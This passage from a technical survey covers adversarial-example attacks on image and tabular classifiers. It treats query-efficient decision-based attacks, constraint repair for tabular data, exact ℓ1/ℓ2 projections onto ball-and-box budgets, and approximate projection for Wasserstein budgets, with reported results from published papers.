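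$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x' + h u_b)\,u_b,$$

where φ is 1 if the probe is adversarial and −1 if it is not. A failed probe therefore counts as evidence for the opposite direction. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Estimate the direction $\hat g$ from the probes.
2. Take a long step along it, shortening the step geometrically until the result is adversarial.
3. Search the straight line from there to the original by repeated halving until the point is back on the boundary.

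Halving the line ten times locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length. For an ℓ∞ distance, the third part clips each pixel to a shrinking range around its original value instead of following the straight line.

Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate points along the true gradient as $h$ approaches zero. Their bound on the error grows with $h^2d^2$, so they set $h$ in proportion to $1/d$. They also prove that with exact gradients and suitable step sizes, the search converges to a stationary point, where the line to the original input is perpendicular to the boundary. As with the Boundary Attack, that point may not be the nearest adversarial example.

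Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *QEBA* that the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $0.8\sqrt{B/d}$ for small $h$, if the probes are orthogonal to one another. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. With 100 probes on a 224 by 224 colour image, the expected cosine is about 0.02. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 59,000 probes.

HopSkipJump improves on the Boundary Attack only partly because it reuses failed probes. On a flat boundary, 100 sideways queries yield about 50 accepted moves, whose sum has a cosine of about 0.015. Using all 100 answers raises the cosine by a factor of √2. The step lengths probably matter more. In the Boundary Attack, each draw is both a test of the boundary and the move itself, so it has to be short enough to pass half the time. HopSkipJump instead tests with steps of about $r/d$ and then moves by $r/\sqrt{t}$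 at iteration $t$.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump had smaller median changes and higher success rates than the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump's probes don't depend on one another, so an evaluator can run them in batches, whereas the Boundary Attack needs each answer before it can draw the next move.

### Restricting the proposals

The cosine formula suggests that reducing the number of dimensions would also save queries. Gradients of image classifiers tend to vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels, but independent noise does not, so most of a random draw is wasted.

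Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, keep the Boundary Attack and change the distribution of its sideways moves in three ways:

- Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, replaces the independent Gaussian noise.
- A mask multiplies the change to each pixel by the current difference between the adversarial image and the original, so that the search concentrates on regions where there is still distance to remove.
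- A gradient from another model, the surrogate, tilts each draw towards a direction that would mislead that model.

They tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against the InceptionV3 classifier. A decision-based attack that starts from an adversarial point always has an adversarial example to return, so they counted an attack as successful only if its example came within an ℓ2 distance of 25.89 of the original, which corresponds to a typical change of 5% of the pixel range. The table gives the share of images for which each attack succeeded.

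| Changes to the proposals | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate gradient | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| Mask | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 72% | 80% |
| All three | 48% | 69% | 85% |

The smooth noise gave the largest single gain, and the surrogate added little. A PGD attack that relied on the surrogate alone reached only 9% after 15,000 queries, but when the surrogate was combined with random draws, its errors did almost no harm.

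Brunner and colleagues also dropped the rule that keeps the acceptance rate near half, because they found the acceptance statistics too noisy to use with fewer than 15,000 queries. Their version shortens both steps after a run of failures and restores them after a success. This works well early on but wastes queries after about the first 10,000.

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to HopSkipJump. QEBA draws its probes from a subspace of $n$ dimensions. If a share ρ of the gradient's length lies in the subspace, the expected cosine becomes

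$$0.8\,\rho\,\sqrt{B/n}.$$

They tried three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. One contains patterns interpolated from a coarse grid of pixels, another low spatial frequencies, and the third the main directions in which other models' gradients vary. They report that ρ can reach 0.5 at this size and that the cosine then rises from 0.02 to about 0.06. Their formula gives about 0.04 for 100 probes, double the original cosine. Matching that in the full space would take four times as many probes.

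In Li and colleagues' experiments, QEBA needed substantially fewer queries than HopSkipJump. They attacked a ResNet-18 model on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, each a starting image and an original, and counted a success when the mean squared change fell to 0.001, a typical change of about eight grey levels. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump had succeeded on 16% of the pairs and the three QEBA versions on 36% to 42%. The rates were 50% and 74% to 76% after 10,000 queries, and 84% and 96% to 98% after 20,000. Each pair counts for two percentage points, so these results can't rank the three subspaces. They also can't be compared with Brunner and colleagues' rates, because the models and distance limits differ.

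A restricted search can miss adversarial examples when the gradient lies mostly outside the subspace. For a randomly chosen subspace, ρ is about $\sqrt{n/d}$, so the two effects cancel. Searching a sixteenth of the dimensions helps only if ρ exceeds 0.25. A model that depends on fine texture, such as differences between adjacent pixels, could have a much lower ρ, and patterns interpolated from a coarse grid cannot produce changes that fine.

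Searching only a subspace, even a favourable one, can make a model look more robust than it is. On a flat boundary, the shortest adversarial change within the subspace is $1/\rho$ times as long as the shortest change overall, so with ρ = 0.5 it is twice as long. If the perturbation budget lies between the two lengths, a search confined to the subspace finds no adversarial example within the budget, although one exists. The results stop at 20,000 queries, so they don't show whether unrestricted HopSkipJump would eventually outperform QEBA.

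The biases in the modified Boundary Attack carry different risks. The surrogate gradient makes some directions more likely to be drawn but excludes none, so a bad surrogate only slows the search. The mask is stricter because it prevents the sideways move from changing any pixel that already matches the original. If the starting image and the original share a background, the search will miss adversarial examples that alter that background.

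### Decision-based attacks on tables

Decision-based attacks work on decision trees, but they rely on any point between two valid images staying within the pixel range. In a table, points between two valid rows satisfy range limits and linear rules such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", but not whole-number or category rules. For example, the point halfway between a 36-month loan and a 60-month loan has 0.5 in both term columns. The Gaussian noise in the sideways move also breaks these rules, along with any exact equation between features.

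*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* measures how far the results can fall outside the valid range. The experiment attacked CatBoost, a decision-tree model, on 1,000 rows of network-traffic data with two numerical features and two categorical ones, protocol and connection state. Each connection state has its own column, which should contain 0 or 1. Unconstrained HopSkipJump produced values up to 247,739 in these columns, and the average for every state was above 700. This is probably because image attacks apply one range to all features, and here that range had to include byte counts.

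The constrained versions run the same attack and then repair the result once. The repair rounds whole-number features and, for each categorical feature, sets the column with the largest value to 1 and the others to 0. In the table below, an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the model's decision at all, while a targeted attack must change it to the chosen class.

| Attack | Success, unconstrained | Success, constrained | Time, unconstrained | Time, constrained |
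|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 68.8% | 9.4% | 420 s | 422 s |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 81.8% | 42.9% | 193 s | 196 s |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 100% | 12.2% | 392 s | 385 s |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 100% | 48.3% | 161 s | 163 s |

The repair removes about half of HopSkipJump's successes and nearly 90% of the Boundary Attack's. Both attacks finish close to the decision boundary, where a small correction can undo the result. The constrained, targeted Boundary Attack changed 109 decisions, but 19 of them ended in a class other than the target because the repair moved the rows after the attack's last query.

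These low rates don't show that the model is robust, because A2PM, a method designed for tables that perturbs categories in defined combinations, changed 89.2% of decisions in 0.17 seconds. The constrained rates may also overstate feasible success. The median constrained HopSkipJump result was at a distance corresponding to a switch of both categories, and the repair doesn't check whether the new state can occur with the new protocol.

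If the attack corrects each candidate before querying the model, it accepts only points that are still adversarial after correction, so a correction at the end can't undo its success. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni et al., 2024) builds the rules into the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. The modified attacks restrict which features the attacker can change, limit values by the statistics of the data, and keep binary and categorical values valid. They represent each category as a single whole number instead of a set of one-hot columns, which prevents two categories from being active at once but imposes an order that the categories may not have.

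Some features in the intensive-care data depend on others through clinical formulas that the attacker can't reproduce. For four of these features, a regression model trained on real rows predicts the new value from the rest of the changed row. The prediction keeps the row plausible but doesn't guarantee that the true formula holds. The method also doesn't handle circular dependencies between features.

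Under these rules, both attacks misled all four tree-based models on 100% of the tested rows of a Twitter dataset with 109 changeable features. On the intensive-care dataset, with 45 changeable features, they succeeded on about 98% to 100% of rows. On a video-transmission dataset with only nine changeable features, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 82.6% of rows against a gradient-boosting model, and HopSkipJump on 57.6%. Since both attacks keep only adversarial points once they have one, many of the failures probably occurred at the start, when no valid combination of the nine features changed the decision. HopSkipJump's advantage on images evidently doesn't carry over to every tabular dataset. Itzhakev and colleagues assumed an unlimited query budget, which is more realistic for a defender testing their own model than for an outside attacker.

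In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) designed proposals for data that mixes numerical and categorical features. Their attack changes one feature at a time, favouring those with high SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It adds Gaussian noise to a numerical feature, then brings the result back into its valid range and rounds it if necessary. It switches a categorical feature to another valid category. Once the decision changes, the attack uses binary search to find the boundary, then moves features back towards their original values one by one, keeping each change only if the row is still adversarial.

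Kazoom and colleagues report success rates between 95% and 100% within ten iterations for every model they tested on five datasets. They describe the attack as needing few queries, but they count iterations, each of which can involve several queries. Their count also leaves out the model outputs needed to estimate the SHAP values.

The success rates are also hard to interpret because the features determine the correct label exactly in two of the datasets. In Balance-Scale, the label is which way a scale tips given the weights and their distances from the centre. In TicTacToe, it is whether a finished board is a win for the first player. The attack reached 100% on both, but moving a weight or changing a square can change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

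## Images under a norm budget: projecting onto a ball and a box

The Boundary Attack moves by random draws and uses projection only to correct them, but PGD ends every step with a projection, so a poor projection affects the whole search. Images have a simple feasible set, because their only domain rule is the pixel range and the attacker can usually change every pixel. The set is then the intersection of a ball of radius ε around the original image $x$ with the box $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The ball and the box are both convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Each is easy to project onto, but applying one projection after the other doesn't always give the projection onto the intersection.

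### Clipping and rescaling

Let $u$ be the point that a gradient step proposes. Under ℓ∞, the ball is itself a box that runs from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ for each pixel value, so its intersection with the pixel range is a smaller box. Projection clips each value to the range that both limits allow:

$$\Pi(u)_i = \min\big(\max(u_i,\ \ell_i),\ h_i\big), \qquad \ell_i = \max(0,\, x_i-\varepsilon), \quad h_i = \min(1,\, x_i+\varepsilon).$$

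The squared distance from $u$ is a sum with one term per pixel value, and the limits apply to each value separately. Minimizing each term within its limits therefore gives the nearest allowed point.

An ℓ2 ball does link the values, but only through the total length of the change. If $u$ is more than ε from $x$, the nearest point of the ball lies on the straight line from $u$ to the centre:

$$\Pi(u) = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{u-x}{\lVert u-x\rVert_2}.$$

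Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball requires soft-thresholding, which reduces the size of every change by the same amount λ and sets changes smaller than λ to zero. The value of λ is chosen so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to ε.

### One projection after the other

The obvious way to satisfy both constraints is to project onto the ball and the box in turn, and either order gives a feasible point for all three distances. If the ball comes first, clipping to the box never moves a value farther from $x$, because $x$ is in the box, so the point stays in the ball. If the box comes first, the ball projection shrinks each change from $x$ without reversing it, so the point stays in the box.

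A feasible point may not be the feasible point nearest to the proposed one. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $x = (0.9, 0.5)$, the proposed point is $u = (1.9, 0.9)$, and ε = 0.4.

| Distance | Ball, then box | Box, then ball | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) |
| ℓ2 | (1.0, 0.649) | (0.997, 0.888) | (1.0, 0.887) |
| ℓ1 | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.85) | (1.0, 0.8) |

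Liang and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference under ℓ∞ and that both orders are exact. For ℓ2 they show by counterexample that neither order is exact in general. They observe that clipping to the box first comes much closer, and AutoAttack's version of PGD uses that order. The example agrees: box then ball misses the exact projection by about 0.003, while ball then box uses only 45% of the budget. (Attacks on tables raise a similar question of order when they combine a repair with a budget projection.)

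*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact ℓ2 projection that takes little more computation. It divides every proposed change by the same number, clips the results to the pixel range, and chooses the number so that the clipped changes have length ε. Here the number is about 1.033.

The ℓ1 row shows the most waste. The proposed changes are 1.0 and 0.4, and soft-thresholding subtracts 0.6 from each, leaving 0.4 and 0. The whole budget goes to the first pixel, which can change by only 0.1, so clipping discards the other 0.3 and the result uses a quarter of the budget. Projecting onto the box and then the ball uses the whole budget, but it reduces the first pixel's change from 0.1 to 0.05, even though the proposed change exceeded that pixel's limit.

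If the loss rises in proportion to the proposed changes, the exact projection raises it by 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22. Projecting onto the box and then the ball raises it by 0.19, and projecting onto the ball and then the box raises it by 0.10.

The box matters most for ℓ1 because ℓ1 budgets are large compared with the pixel range. Typical budgets for small photographs are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An ℓ1 ball of radius 12 contains points where a single pixel value has changed by 12, but pixel values range from 0 to 1, so none can change by more than 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) prove that projecting onto the ball and then the box never gives a larger ℓ1 perturbation than the exact projection, and gives a strictly smaller one under fairly weak conditions. In a simulation of PGD steps that changed fewer than 50 values each, the exact projection stayed on the surface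 of the ball, while the two-step projection landed far inside. A search that uses the two-step projection can hardly reach some parts of the feasible set, and those parts may contain the adversarial examples.

### Deriving the exact ℓ1 projection

Let $a_i = u_i - x_i$ be the proposed change to pixel value $i$, and let $\gamma_i$ be the room it has in that direction, which is $1 - x_i$ for an increase and $x_i$ for a decrease. Moving the value the opposite way would use up budget and end farther from $u$, so the nearest point never does so. Only the size $w_i$ of each change is unknown:

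$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(|a_i| - w_i\right)^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \gamma_i, \quad \sum_i w_i \le \varepsilon.$$

Without the budget, each value would be a separate problem. We can separate them anyway by charging a price λ for each unit of budget and minimising, for each $i$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a_i| - w_i\right)^2 + \lambda w_i.$$

This is a parabola with its lowest point at $w_i = |a_i| - \lambda$. The best permitted value is therefore that number clipped to the available room:

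$$w_i(\lambda) = \min\big(\gamma_i,\ \max(0,\ |a_i| - \lambda)\big).$$

The exact projection soft-thresholds the changes and then clips them, as projecting onto the ball and then the box does, but it chooses λ so that the clipped changes meet the budget. Let $W(\lambda)$ be the sum of the $w_i(\lambda)$. If $W(0)$ is at most ε, clipping alone is enough. Otherwise, $W$ falls continuously to zero as λ rises, so it equals ε at some λ. Because the problem is convex, the changes at that λ give the nearest feasible point.

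Croce and Hein find λ as follows.

1. List two breakpoints for each pixel value: $|a_i| - \gamma_i$, where the change starts to fall below its limit, and $|a_i|$, where it reaches zero.
2. Sort all $2d$ breakpoints.
3. Go through them in order from λ = 0. Between neighbouring breakpoints, $W$ is a straight line whose downward slope is the number of changes that are neither at zero nor at their limit.
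4. Stop at the stretch where $W$ crosses ε, and solve the linear equation there.

Sorting takes on the order of $d \log d$ operations, and everything else takes a few passes over the pixel values. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone takes about as much computation.

In the example, the first pixel has $|a| = 1.0$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and the second has $|a| = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. At λ = 0 the changes are 0.1 and 0.4, which total 0.5 and exceed the budget of 0.4. The first pixel stays at its limit until λ reaches 0.9, so at first only the second change shrinks as λ grows, and $W(\lambda) = 0.5 - \lambda$. Setting this to 0.4 gives λ = 0.1, changes of 0.1 and 0.3, and the point (1.0, 0.8).

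Wang and colleagues published the same formula two years earlier. They find λ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Thirty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a billion, and each halving takes one pass over the pixel values.

They also project onto an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many values can change. That set isn't convex, but projecting onto it is still simple. The projection clips every value, then keeps the changes that most reduce the distance to $u$. With one change allowed, the example keeps the first pixel's change of 0.1 because it reduces the squared distance by 0.19, while the second pixel's change of 0.4 would reduce it by only 0.16.

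### The ℓ1 attacks of 2021

PGD was the standard gradient attack for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 by 2021, but its ℓ1 versions were weaker than other ℓ1 attacks. Croce and Hein attributed this to both the projection and the direction of each step. Over an ℓ1 ball alone, the direction that raises the loss fastest changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. The box limits how far that value can change, so the best step changes it to its limit, then does the same for the value with the next largest gradient, and so on until the budget runs out. A pixel value drawn uniformly from the range can change by one half on average, so a budget of 12 should change about 24 values (the exact expectation is 24.67).

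Changing 25 of an image's 3,072 values at a time is still slow. SLIDE, an ℓ1 version of PGD from 2019, always changes 1% of them. Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts with 20% and adapts as it goes:

- Every 4% of the iterations, it sets the number of values per step to two-thirds of the number changed in the best example so far.
- If that number has hardly fallen, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best example.
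- It spends the first 30% of its iterations on a budget of 3ε, the next 30% on 2ε and the rest on ε, projecting onto the smaller set at each change.

The larger budgets help because the points with the highest loss probably lie on edges and corners of the feasible set, which take many steps to reach. A larger ball contains these points in its interior.

The main experiment attacked 12 existing or newly trained models on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, with ε = 12. The gradient attacks in the table had 100 iterations each. B&B starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary using gradients. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores, had 5,000 queries. The first column gives the distances that each model's training was meant to cover.

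| Training | Accuracy without attack | SLIDE | B&B | ℓ1-APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, using ℓ1-APGD | 87.1% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 71.8% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 50.4% | 68.4% |
| ℓ2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 35.2% | 27.1% | 50.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 90.3% | 19.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 34.5% |
| ℓ∞, misleading gradients | 79.4% | 33.3% | 72.6% | 41.4% | 20.2% |

On every model except the one with misleading gradients, ℓ1-APGD left the lowest robust accuracy of any gradient attack, making it the strongest. On six of the other 11 models, it left robust accuracy more than four percentage points lower than the next best attack did.

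The exact projection accounts for only part of the gap between SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD. Croce and Hein ran three kinds of attack with both projections on two of the models. The exact one helped in almost every case, but it improved SLIDE and another earlier version of PGD only slightly. ℓ1-APGD gained more from it, especially on a model trained for ℓ2. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the adaptive steps and the shrinking budget. SLIDE's fixed 1% explains only a little of the gap. Even with the best of five settings for each model, SLIDE did worse than ℓ1-APGD on 11 of the 12 models.

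Square Attack, which searches without gradients, also benefits from a good projection. Its versions for distances other than ℓ1 draw a change on the surface of the ball and then clip the result to the pixel range. This worked poorly for ℓ1, so Croce and Hein tripled the size of the change and applied the exact projection instead. The resulting attack was stronger on every model than the two earlier ℓ1 attacks that need only queries.

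Croce and Hein's ℓ1-AutoAttack combines two versions of ℓ1-APGD, which maximise different losses, with Square Attack and a gradient attack called FAB. It lowered one model's robust accuracy to 7.6%, from the 59.6% reported in the paper that introduced the model. The robust accuracy of a model trained for all three distances fell from a published 54.0% to 46.8%. Croce and Hein also compared ℓ1-AutoAttack with five earlier attacks combined, counting an image as misclassified if any of the five succeeded on it. ℓ1-AutoAttack matched or beat this combined result on eight of the 12 models with less than half the total computation, and was at most 0.7 points behind on the rest.

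Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, can leave the model vulnerable to stronger attacks if it uses a weak ℓ1 attack. A model trained on ten-step SLIDE examples stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero. Training on ten-step ℓ1-APGD examples avoided this collapse. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's examples all change similar numbers of pixels, so training never covers the rest of the feasible set, but they leave the explanation open.

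The code for the new attacks is in AutoAttack's public repository, which makes ℓ1-AutoAttack easy to run. But Liang and colleagues noted in 2023 that RobustBench, a widely used benchmark, had leaderboards only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They ran ℓ1-APGD on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 1,200, and the accuracy of both models they tested fell to 0%. Croce and Hein had used a budget of 60 on ImageNet. A budget 20 times larger may be too large to distinguish the two models, and without a common leaderboard there is less pressure to agree on a budget.

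### Changing variables instead of clipping

Carlini and Wagner's change of variables, $x'_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, removes the need to project onto the box. The drawback appears in its derivative:

$$\frac{dx'_i}{dw_i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tanh^2 w_i\right) = 2x'_i(1 - x'_i).$$

The derivative of the pixel value with respect to $w_i$ is 0.5 at mid-grey, 0.18 at a pixel value of 0.9, and about 0.008 at one grey level below white on an 8-bit image, which is 64 times smaller than at mid-grey. A small derivative reduces both the gradient with respect to $w_i$ and the effect of a change in $w_i$ on the pixel. For the same gradient with respect to the pixel, a plain gradient step therefore moves the nearly white pixel about 4,000 times less than a mid-grey one. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each variable, which removes most of the first effect but not the second. A pixel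 at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w_i$, so an implementation has to move it slightly inward before the search starts.

Clipping inside the loss function, another way to avoid projection, is worse in this respect. Once a variable leaves the pixel range, the clipped value no longer changes with it, so its gradient is exactly zero and can't guide it back into range.

Carlini and Wagner control the distance by adding it to the objective. Under ℓ∞, we could instead rescale the tanh formula to the smaller range from $\ell_i$ to $h_i$, which would enforce both limits at once. But ℓ∞ attacks tend to push most pixels to the ends of that range, where the gradient of tanh vanishes. PGD with clipping moves pixels to the ends in a few steps and can still move them back. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, no such formula works one pixel at a time, because how far each pixel can move depends on how much the others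 have changed.

### Dykstra's alternating projections

Repeating the two projections doesn't correct the errors in the table, because the result of one pass is already in both the ball and the box, so a second pass doesn't change it. Dykstra's algorithm fixes these errors by storing a correction for each set, which is what the last projection onto that set removed. All corrections start at zero, and $z$ starts at $u$. The algorithm then does the following for each set in turn:

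1. Add the set's correction to $z$, giving $v$.
2. Project $v$ onto the set, giving the new $z$.
3. Store $v - z$ as the set's new correction.

For the ℓ1 example, the first five rounds give these points:

| Round | After the ball | After the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.3, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1.25, 0.55) | (1.0, 0.55) |
| 3 | (1.125, 0.675) | (1.0, 0.675) |
| 4 | (1.063, 0.738) | (1.0, 0.738) |
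| 5 | (1.031, 0.769) | (1.0, 0.769) |

The first round gives the same wasteful result as projecting onto the ball and then the box. The ball projection removes (0.6, 0.4), and the second round adds this back before projecting again, so the second pixel can receive more of the budget. From the second round onwards, the error halves each round, and after ten rounds the point is within 0.001 of (1.0, 0.8). The ball's correction approaches (0.1, 0.1), the exact threshold λ for each pixel.

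If the sets are closed and convex and have a point in common, Dykstra's algorithm converges to the nearest point in their intersection, but it may take a long time. If the proposed first pixel were 10.9 instead of 1.9, the exact projection would be the same, but the algorithm would stay at (1.0, 0.5) for 31 rounds before moving. A program that stops when the point stops changing would therefore return the wrong answer. Stopping early can also leave a point that is in the last set but slightly outside another.

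The sorting method is better for one ball and one box. Dykstra's algorithm becomes useful when there are more sets, each with a simple projection. One such set could be the records that satisfy a linear rule, such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts". If both counts have the same scale, projecting a record with 14 open accounts and 10 total accounts onto this set changes both counts to 12. The algorithm can alternate between projections for many such rules, a budget and a set of ranges. It cannot guarantee the nearest point when features must be whole numbers or one-hot categories, because those sets aren't convex.

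### What determines the cost

The exact projections for ℓ2 and ℓ1 both reduce a problem with $d$ unknowns to a search for one number, the Lagrange multiplier on the norm budget. This works because the budget is the only constraint that links the pixels. For a given multiplier, each pixel has its own formula, and the norm of the resulting perturbation never increases as the multiplier grows.

The same idea works when the linking condition is the model's decision. DeepFool projects onto its flat approximation of the decision boundary and then clips to the pixel range, which can move the point off that surface. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced FAB, which finds the nearest point that is both on the surface and in the box. If the surface doesn't intersect the box, FAB moves as close to the surface as the box allows.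 The projection again takes on the order of $d \log d$ operations for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. FAB builds on *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which generated adversarial examples within a box for a linear approximation of the model, using the same order of operations.

These projections take little computation compared with running the model. Projecting a 224 by 224 colour photograph requires sorting 301,056 breakpoints, which takes about five million comparisons. One forward pass through ResNet-50 takes roughly four billion multiplications, and a gradient step also needs a backward pass. The measured times are consistent with this. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 iterations took about 25 seconds for SLIDE and 27 for ℓ1-APGD, so the exact projection and the adaptive steps together added at most about a tenth. On ImageNet,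 with 49 times as many values per image and a larger network, ℓ1-APGD took 254 seconds, about nine times as long.

Projection can be fast even with many features. Projecting onto an ℓ2 ball with 100 features takes only a few hundred arithmetic operations, whereas rejection sampling from the bounding cube almost never produces a point inside the ball. Projection becomes slow when many conditions link the same features, so that a single Lagrange multiplier no longer lets each feature be computed separately. It also becomes slow when the budget uses a distance with no projection formula, such as one that measures how much brightness must move between pixels and how far.

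## Images under a transport-distance budget: when projection has no formula

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed a budget for adversarial examples that limits how much brightness moves and how far. This budget has no projection formula, so they ran PGD with an approximate projection. A year later, an attack with a more accurate projection cut one model's robust accuracy from 65.6% to 3.4% at the same budget. Most of the model's apparent robustness under the earlier attack was an artefact of that attack's projection.

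### The cost of moving brightness

Wasserstein distance treats an image's pixel values as amounts of mass. Moving an amount $m$ of mass a distance of $s$ pixels takes $ms$ units of work, and the distance between two images is the least total work needed to turn one into the other.

| Changed image | Transport cost | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
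| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Shifting the bright pixel by two places instead of one doubles the transport distance but leaves the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances unchanged. The ℓ∞ distance is already at its maximum after a one-place shift. Spreading the brightness evenly gives the same transport distance as the one-place shift, but smaller ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances.

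Wong and colleagues scale each image so its mass adds up to 1. A budget of ε = 0.1 allows a search to move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 5% by two. Shifting a whole digit on a black background by one pixel requires a budget of exactly 1, so the budgets below, at most 0.5 for digits, are too small even for that. Total mass also has to stay the same, so the search can't make the whole image brighter.

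### Projection as a transport plan

To compute the distance, we need a transport plan $P$, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. Let $C_{ij}$ be the distance between those pixels, $x$ the original image and $u$ the point that a gradient step proposes. The projection is the image $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z,\;P \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - z\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = z_j, \quad \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \le \varepsilon.$$

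Each row of the transport plan must sum to the value of a pixel in the original image, and each column to the value of a pixel in the new one. Each new pixel value depends on mass from many old pixels, so no single multiplier splits the problem into a separate formula for each pixel.

The transport plan has $d^2$ entries for $d$ pixel values. Wong and colleagues reduce this by letting mass move only within a small square around its starting pixel, and only within one colour channel. A 5 by 5 square leaves at most 25 entries per pixel value.

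| Images | Pixel values | Entries in a full plan | Entries with 5 by 5 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 614,656 | 19,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 76,800 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | 3.8 million |

Every image that a local plan produces is still within the original budget, but the search misses any example that requires moving mass more than two pixels horizontally or vertically.

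### Projected Sinkhorn

Even the smaller problem takes too long for a standard solver to run at every PGD step. Wong and colleagues therefore add an entropy term, $\gamma\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$, which favours plans that spread mass over many destinations. Introduce a multiplier $r_i$ for each row, $s_j$ for each column and $\lambda$ for the budget, all scaled by γ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

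$$P_{ij} = \exp(r_i + s_j - \lambda C_{ij} - 1), \qquad z_j = u_j - \gamma s_j.$$

The whole plan now follows from $2d + 1$ numbers. Maximising the dual problem finds them, and the method does this by updating one group at a time:

1. Choose each $r_i$ so that row $i$ adds up to $x_i$. This has a simple formula.
2. Choose each $s_j$ so that column $j$ adds up to $u_j - \gamma s_j$. Here $s_j$ appears both inside and outside an exponential, so the solution uses a special function called Lambert's W.
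3. Take a Newton step on λ, raising it if the plan costs more than the budget and lowering it if the plan costs less. Shorten the step if λ would become negative.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle, then return $u - \gamma s$.

The name comes from Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix until they sum to given totals. On CIFAR-10, the projection took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images. Wong and colleagues allowed up to 400 PGD steps, which would take four to five minutes per batch at that rate.

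At a budget of 0.1, their attack lowered a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A model they trained on the attack's examples kept 76% accuracy. They acknowledged that the projection was approximate, but argued that its results still lay inside the budget, so every adversarial example was valid. Their argument holds for the transport budget, but it doesn't establish how much of that budget the attack uses.

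### How far inside the budget the results lie

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) measured this directly in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*. They drew two random 400-pixel images, each with a total mass of 1, with a distance of 0.797 between them. They then projected one onto transport balls around the other and computed the exact distance of each result with a linear programming solver.

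| Entropy weight γ | Distance, radius 0.5 | Rounds | Distance, radius 1.0 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tested | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| Smaller | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| Smallest that worked | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Numerical failure | | Numerical failure | |
| Exact answer | 0.500 | | 0.797 | |

With a radius of 1.0, the second image was already feasible, so projection should have left it unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn moved it at least 30% closer to the centre. Lowering γ reduces this error but takes more iterations, and the computation fails numerically before the error becomes negligible.

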